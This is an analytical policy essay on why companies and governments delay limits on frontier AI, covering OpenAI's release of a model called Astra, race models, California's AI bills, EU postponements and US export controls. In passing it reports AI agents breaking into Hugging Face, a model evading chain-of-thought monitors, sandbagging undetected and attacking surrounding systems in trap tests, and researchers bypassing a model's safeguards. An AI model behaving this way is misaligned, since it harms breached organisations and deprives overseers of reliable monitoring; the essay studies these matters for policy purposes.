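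OpenAI described the new rules on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a small-scale if-then commitment, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

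OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover 20 known ones.

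OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, two days after confirming the level and 27 days after first raising the possibility. Anyone could use it, but at first only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. The company also set traps based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. The previous model tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra did not try in any.

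OpenAI released Astra, its most dangerous model to date, even though it had found that one of its safeguards was weakening. The company relies partly on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The monitors did not detect Astra doing badly on a test on purpose when testers told it to, and Astra could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

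### Did the framework work or the line bend?

One reading is that the framework worked. OpenAI had described the dangerous ability in advance, looked for it, and told the public before it was sure. It accepted delays and higher computing costs, and the model it released was safer than the previous one on most of OpenAI's measures. If-then commitments are meant to get safeguards in place before a model goes on sale, so a short delay could mean that preparation went well.

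On the other reading, the threshold stopped constraining OpenAI once a valuable model reached it. OpenAI paused only part of its training, judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and released the model within a month. It also announced that month that it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects this kind of flexibility from every leading developer. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. But he also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold.

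A release after four weeks is consistent with both readings. The table lists evidence that would help to separate them.

| Evidence | Suggests that the framework worked | Suggests that the line bent |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI set its standard for adequate safeguards | Before it saw Astra's results | While it prepared the release |
| Who could have stopped the release | Outside assessors as well as OpenAI | OpenAI alone |
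| How far the release date moved | By weeks or months | Hardly at all |
| What the revised framework requires for the next such model | The same safeguards or stronger | Weaker safeguards |

The public evidence on the first two rows leans towards the second reading. OpenAI wrote many of its detailed security rules in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, but it did not say any of them could block the release. On the third row, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to delay the model, but the original release date is not public. The large run is firmer evidence for the first reading, because OpenAI held it back for several weeks when it could have gone ahead.

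Astra is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if its safeguards failed their tests and it had to choose between a long delay and a release that broke its own rules. That situation would be the most informative, but OpenAI did not face it with Astra, at least by its own assessment.

### Why companies keep going

Both companies slowed some of their work, but neither stopped, as Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The usual explanation is that each fears losing to the others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this fear in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

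Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

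When two teams know each other's abilities, the one in front chooses:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The lead is measured on the same scale as the slowdown that complete safety would cause. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, its rival would win with a safety level of only 0.1. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level.

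Anthropic's current policy follows similar reasoning. The company's promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead, which may be rare because several developers are close together at the frontier.

In the model, information can also make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either team's ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk rises to 67%. Teams that know the race is close cut their precautions to win it. Published test scores could have this effect on AI companies. But the model leaves out regulators and the public, who need some of the same information to make companies act responsibly.

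The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), studied when such a race needs a regulator. In their model, companies either follow safety rules or ignore them. A company that ignores them moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and companies tend to copy whichever behaviour pays better. If the prize is close, so that winning it matters more than earnings along the way, the answer depends on the risk of that setback. Suppose that ignoring the rules makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Two points then matter:

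Society is better off if companies follow the rules when the risk is above 1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 33%

Companies tend to follow the rules unprompted when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5) ≈ 78%

Regulation is useful between 33% and 78%, where companies ignore rules that would benefit everyone. Below 33%, the model implies that the benefits of the rules don't justify how much they slow progress. Above 78%, companies follow the rules out of self-interest, so regulation isn't needed.

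The answer changes if the prize is far away, because earnings along the way then matter more and a company has more to lose from a setback. Han and colleagues find that companies in a long race can be more cautious than is best for society, in which case a regulator should encourage them to take risks. When to start limiting AI therefore depends partly on the length of the race, and companies that expect very powerful AI within a few years are behaving as if the race were short.

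The percentages don't apply directly to AI. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Han and colleagues found similar patterns when the harm was shared, but models of this kind can't estimate how large the risk from a frontier AI system is.

### When stopping alone makes sense

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that if the danger is great enough, it is rational for a company to stop even if nobody else does. A company gains nothing by winning a race if its own AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Stopping would at least delay the disaster, and a rival might also reconsider, so the usual objection that the rival would build the same thing anyway is much weaker in this case.

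The race model gives this argument some support. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader has a 20% chance of a safe victory, so racing is worth 0.2 to it. If it publicly withdraws instead, its rival has no one left to beat and can choose complete safety, an outcome the former leader values at 0.5. Withdrawing alone is therefore worth more than twice as much as racing. With a lead of 0.3, the race would be less dangerous, because the leader could race at a safety level of 0.6, and staying in would be better than withdrawing.

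The result depends on how the rival responds. If the rival kept its safety level at 0.1, withdrawing would be worth only 0.05, a quarter of the value of racing. It might do so because it doubted that the leader had stopped, or because a third company was close behind. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on the second possibility, since Anthropic expects less careful developers to take the lead if it stops.

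That case is reasonable if Anthropic's models would be much safer than its rivals' models. It gets weaker as the danger grows. If a careful company's AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's had a 50% chance, the careful company could do a lot of good by winning the race. If the figures were 90% and 95%, winning would do little good, and racing would probably bring the catastrophe forward. A company that uses this argument should therefore give the public an estimate of how dangerous its own models are, as well as a comparison with its rivals' models.

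There is little evidence about how rivals respond to a real pause. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic did not follow. It told Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one. But OpenAI had stopped only part of its training, and for only two weeks, so Anthropic's response is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year.

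## Why do governments wait, and what has made them act?

Companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone could ask a government to slow them all down, and some of their employees have begun to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Governments have still been slow to impose limits, and uncertain evidence is only one reason.

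### Who gains from waiting

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $5 each. The rule would save the public an expected $1.5 billion and cost the companies $500 million, so it is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon supporting it to save $5.

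Many people also share the companies' financial interest in AI. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth depends on shares. A limit that made investors doubt those expectations would hurt people saving for retirement as well as the companies.

Politicians get little credit for preventing harm. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with spending on natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An early limit on AI is also preparation, and if it worked, voters would see what they had given up but not the harm it had prevented.

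### Rivals, evidence and divided powers

The most common argument against American limits is that they would let China get ahead. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order meant to override or penalise burdensome state AI laws so that the United States "wins the AI race", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it. Whether a limit would let China catch up depends on how long it lasts. If the best Chinese models are several months behind, a three-week delay to one American model makes little difference, but a year's pause could erase the lead.

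Governments also depend on companies for evidence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate. But a legislature would have to pass a law to establish both, and the companies hold much of the evidence that might persuade it to do so.

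Authority over AI is divided too. According to the legal publication Just Security, a US president who wanted to license frontier models would need a new or existing law that authorized it, and courts would quickly block an attempt without one. Congress can take years to act. The states can move faster, but under the December order they risk federal challenges if they do.

### What sudden events change

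In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political support mostly develop separately, and that a new policy becomes possible for a short time when they come together. A disaster can create such an opportunity by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. Kingdon called such disasters focusing events.

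Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by studying how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. It also does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify.

Many such events changed little, though some led to new laws. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law it had debated for more than a decade. Hurricanes do far more damage, but Birkland found that they seldom led to new prevention policies, partly because few organised groups press for prevention between storms. Earthquakes had more effect because seismologists and engineers already had proposals to offer.

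Organised opposition can also stop a government from acting after a tragedy. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gun-rights groups fought a proposal to widen background checks on gun buyers, and the US Senate rejected it four months after the shooting.

A dramatic AI incident will therefore probably lead to a limit mainly where someone has a proposal ready and opponents are too weak to block it. Whether officials can act under existing laws probably matters too.

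### California's veto and the milder law that followed

California passed its first frontier AI law, SB 53, without a focusing event. In 2024 the state legislature overwhelmingly passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. According to The Hill, it would have required safety tests before release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off models they controlled, and the state could have held them liable for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

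Newsom (2024) accepted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of how the technology was developing.

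SB 53 met only the last of these objections. Newsom had asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a response to their report. But SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and added a revenue test, so it does even less about dangerous models from small developers.

The bigger difference lies in what the two bills would have made developers do.

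| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish, and submit to the attorney general | Publish |
| Tests before release | Required | Developers set and publish their own approach |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new state board | A state department recommends yearly updates |
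| Penalties | Liability for harm or an imminent threat | Fines for breaking the law's own duties |

SB 53 left out most of the duties in the earlier bill that could have delayed a model or made its developer liable for damage. It kept the requirement to publish safety plans, added a way for companies and the public to report incidents, and protected employees who reveal serious risks. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports that the earlier bill would have had outside auditors check the plans.

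One reasonable defence of Newsom is that a size threshold matters less in a disclosure law, because people are less likely to mistake disclosure for protection. But this doesn't explain why he approved a law with the flaw he had criticised most. The burden on companies probably influenced him too. Michigan Public reported at the time of the veto that he had called the requirements stringent and a possible burden on California's leading AI companies in a global race.

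Federal inaction both helped and hindered a state law. After the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies faced no binding restrictions, "particularly given Congress's continuing paralysis", according to Legal Dive. A year later, the governor's office cited federal inaction as a reason to sign SB 53. But the federal government might still override the new law, as Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*.

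### The EU postpones duties for familiar harms

The European Union delayed part of its AI law even though it had already set a timetable. The AI Act took effect in stages from 2024. Its strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed those duties when it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

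The EU has delayed the duties on stand-alone high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models and the existing bans on certain AI practices, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It also banned some further practices.

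The official reason was that technical standards were late. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, these standards give companies practical ways to comply. Without them, a company might know that its hiring software had to be accurate and fair but not how to prove it. This is a good reason for some delay, since companies could have spent heavily on compliance work that the final standards made useless.

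But uncertainty about harm can't explain why the EU postponed these duties, because some of the harms they cover were well known. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Yet the EU kept the duties for frontier models, whose worst dangers are more disputed.

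The number of companies affected is a better explanation. Only a few companies build frontier models, but banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe use high-risk systems. In July 2025, executives from more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. The late standards gave lawmakers a practical reason to grant much of that request.

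### Washington acts in June 2026

In the United States, the focusing event was Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found software flaws that nobody had noticed for almost two decades. The model showed that greater harm was possible, though nobody had yet used it to cause a disaster. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models.

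*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

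*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that Trump had declined to sign it because it was too regulatory. The post describes the signed order as a win for officials worried about safety over those who wanted faster development. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, also sees the order as an attempt to reconcile opposition to regulation with serious risks to national security.

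The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a danger. The order provided no new money for the work.

Ten days later, the government imposed a binding limit. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. On 12 June, it received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the order, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

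The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Concern that China might gain access to the model reportedly prompted the order, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Rivalry makes a government reluctant to slow its own companies, but it can therefore also lead the government to restrict a model that a rival might use.

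By Anthropic's account, the evidence looks thin. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic tested the reported method and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government researchers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

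Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. The order may have been a false alarm, but nobody outside the government can confirm that. Briefly withdrawing a model on weak evidence can be sensible if the possible harm is large and officials check the evidence quickly. Here the check took almost three weeks, and Anthropic said the model reached hundreds of millions of people.

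The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to approved US organisations. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to detect security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so users were still inconvenienced after access returned.

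### A licence by another name?

The action against Anthropic also affected its competitors. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think this should become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

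Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps amount to licensing. No single step creates a licence, he writes, but a company that has seen a rival lose its product will hardly feel free to refuse a request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the government's framework covered or who could see it.

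People with different politics reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order. The strongest evidence for this view is that OpenAI held back a finished model until officials approved it. But OpenAI had no published legal duty to wait, and the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

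In practice, the arrangement has the main effect of a licence without the usual protections. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer can read the standard, supply evidence and appeal against a refusal. The government finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it, and by early November was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

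Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's work for the Defense Department, and Conner suspects that officials could use control over releases to punish opponents. He concedes that the June action may still have been legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

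The administration's earlier reluctance probably made the limit worse. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts, according to PYMNTS. They then used export controls, a power they already had. Those controls suit dangers that come from foreign access, but criminals in the United States can exploit a flaw in a safeguard just as well as foreign ones.

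### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. The break-ins were sudden and, unlike Mythos, had victims. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in August that Congress needed to pass the act that year.

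The central idea resembles one that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Kingdon's theory would predict this, because an event often gives new support to an existing proposal. But the proposal may not fit the event well. OpenAI could already stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so a legal duty to keep an off switch would probably have changed little.

California relied on the courts. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). A lawsuit does not need a majority in Congress, and it may force a company to hand over internal records. But lawsuits are a slow way to set a general rule, and a judge will decide whether OpenAI is responsible for past harm, a narrower question than when other developers should stop.

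The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August that summer, but this was unrelated to the break-in because lawmakers had set the date in advance. Several US senators asked the administration for information about its testing framework. Conner treats the Kill Switch Act and another bill, the Frontier Act, as early attempts at a proper system. So far the break-in has led to more proposals and legal claims than binding rules, as one would expect from Birkland's work where opponents remain strong.

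### Public worry and a president's changing views

Politicians can't easily blame the delay on a lack of public concern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

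Politicians can respond to these poll answers in many ways, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, a disclosure law or just more caution from companies. The polls also do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

Voters have been much more decisive about data centres. In November 2026 they opposed them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire published in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Residents can identify these harms and organise against a particular building, but they cannot do the same with a future AI model. The votes suggest that public worry leads to limits more readily when the harm is local and people can vote directly on the remedy.

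President Trump's statements about AI changed several times that autumn. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press, and announced an AI task force on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

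The changes are easier to explain by different pressures, including public worry, investors and competition with China, than by new evidence about the technology. As a result, companies face what Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

### Would clearer evidence have ended the delay?

The best case for attributing the delay to uncertain evidence comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Now that it considers the risks clear, it wants testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block releases.

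A developer has commercial reasons to prefer transparency to stricter rules, so Amodei's account is not neutral. It is still plausible, because even people who favoured regulation disagreed about what to require. Mythos also partly supports his account, because its clear demonstration of hacking ability led an administration that had campaigned against regulation to act within eight weeks. But the danger it revealed was to national security, which the administration already cared about.

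From 2024 to 2026, governments did not act faster where the evidence was stronger, which suggests that weak evidence is not the main cause of delay.

| Decision | Evidence of harm at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Disputed | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Disputed | Became law with milder duties |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Well documented for some uses | Postponed by at least a year |
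| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Disputed | Government restricted them three days after release |

Four decisions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the limits differed in severity. SB 1047 is still a useful case because California's legislature was willing to impose strict duties based on the evidence available in 2024, despite the uncertainty that gave Newsom a respectable reason not to sign. The bill would have required developers to test their models and be able to shut them down.

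Uncertain evidence probably explains why the first laws mainly required disclosure, but it explains less of the delay in passing stricter ones. Even if the dangers had been undisputed in 2024, companies would have resisted liability, American officials would have feared losing to China, and Congress would have been divided. Clear evidence would have weakened all three obstacles, but the history of asbestos suggests this could have taken decades.

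## Can limits begin before the evidence is settled?

A government can start limiting AI while people still dispute its dangers, provided that its first rules either do little damage if they turn out to be wrong or help settle the dispute.

### Rules that produce evidence

In July 2025, twenty researchers described in the journal *Science* how AI laws could produce the evidence that later laws will need. They wanted governments to encourage developers to test models before release, with outsiders checking the work. Governments would also require large developers to tell the public more about their safety practices. After release, officials would collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency does for cyberattacks.

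The group also wanted legal protection for independent researchers. Researchers often have to bypass a model's safeguards to find out whether criminals could misuse it. That breaches most developers' terms of service, so they risk a ban or a lawsuit.

These rules take some staff time and require developers to give up some secrecy. But they don't stop a dangerous model, so somebody has to act on the information they produce. The group therefore suggested pairing the rules with if-then rules for governments, similar to the companies' if-then commitments.

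A reporting rule can fail if it is unclear about what must be reported. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. The act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can therefore argue that a near miss does not count, even though regulators most need to know about near misses if they are to act before anyone is hurt.

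Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object more broadly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence can be a delaying tactic, as it was for the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. They add that even an honest demand biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They still value evidence, and want governments to make finding it the first aim of regulation. The *Science* group gives the same warning about tobacco, so the two groups would probably support many of the same early rules. It is harder to decide how much proof a stricter rule should need.

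The virus laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests what a high standard would involve. Suppose a government will act only on a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in beginners' success, from the 6.6% seen without AI to 13.2%. By the standard formula, the number of people needed in each group is:

7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

That is about 630 people, four times as many as took part. Even the smaller trial was out of date by the time its results appeared. Anyone who asks for better evidence before a limit begins should therefore say what result would be enough and how long getting it would take.

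### Rules that tighten or lapse

Another approach is to start with a mild rule and tighten it as the danger grows. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder" of this kind, according to a summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In July, it counted the goal as met by the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June.

The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a company that builds a powerful model but sells nothing, which the revenue tests in California and New York would not. Covered developers would have to publish regular risk reports, have an independent evaluator review them, and protect their models from theft. The government could block a release that posed a significant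 risk of catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) adds that a capability threshold may have to supplement the compute threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Transparency laws such as SB 53 are the step below this one. Amodei thinks a stricter step may be needed, perhaps soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he does not want governments to take it yet. His company proposes that policymakers begin gently and adapt as models improve. Unless policymakers also set a trigger for each step, they will have to argue about when to start each one.

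A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a false alarm easier to correct, and supporters of the rule have to defend it again using what people have learnt since. The usual objection is that temporary rules become permanent. Robert Peel revived Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent.

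But some temporary rules do end. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, and the ban lapsed on schedule ten years later. This is probably because gun-rights groups fought to end the ban, whereas security agencies fought to keep their powers. AI companies would likewise resist renewing a limit that cost them a lot of money, so such a limit is more likely to end too early than to last too long. But large companies might defend a licence requirement that kept small rivals out of the market.

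Rules with an expiry date can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Legal protection for American companies that share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to restore it. An expiry date therefore suits a severe limit such as a pause better than a reporting duty, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary. If the reporting duty lapsed, legislators would lose the information they need to review the stricter rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit needs no expiry date, because the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

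### Making developers prove that a model is safe

Most rules so far let a developer release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. A government could reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the developer would then have to wait instead of releasing the model.

The developer would make its argument in a safety case, a document that explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

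A safety case for a frontier model might begin with the claim that releasing it will not lead to a biological attack. The developer would then break this into smaller claims that people can check, for example that filters stop novices from getting help, that thieves cannot copy the model, and that staff would notice misuse in time to withdraw the model. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of experts' attempts to beat the filters.

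*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. The later arguments depend more on how the model behaves outside tests, which is hard to establish if it can recognise a test.

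Long arguments also accumulate doubt. Suppose a safety case depends on five claims all being true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only 77% sure of the conclusion:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the assessor would have to be 99.8% sure of each claim. Backup safeguards help. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only 1% of the time. But a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive a similar one.

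The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown safely for decades must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because similar earlier models were.

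Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would have several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and average their figures. The team, from the AI Futures Project, admits that companies would press the assessors for lenient answers. It also points out how loose its example of a 1% monthly risk ceiling is by the standards of aviation. US regulators allow an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. There are about 730 hours in a month, so the AI ceiling works out at:

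0.01 ÷ 730 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−5 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit

The harm would also be far worse than a plane crash, but the team thinks 1% might be extremely hard to achieve. If they are right, a government that demanded proof of safety by aviation standards would in effect be imposing a ban, and should say so.

### Building brakes before deciding to use them

A government that is not ready to slow AI down can still make sure it could do so later. In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, makes a general case for this ability. He describes a range of AI capabilities that people can develop safely and a frontier of capabilities that keeps advancing. Safety research widens the safe range, and risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the edge of that range. Capability restraint, the ability to hold the frontier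 back, matters because safety research or risk evaluation may not keep up with the frontier.

The AI company employees whose petition came up earlier asked for this ability. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, they wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They did not ask for a pause or slowdown at the time, or say what the tools should be or when to use them.

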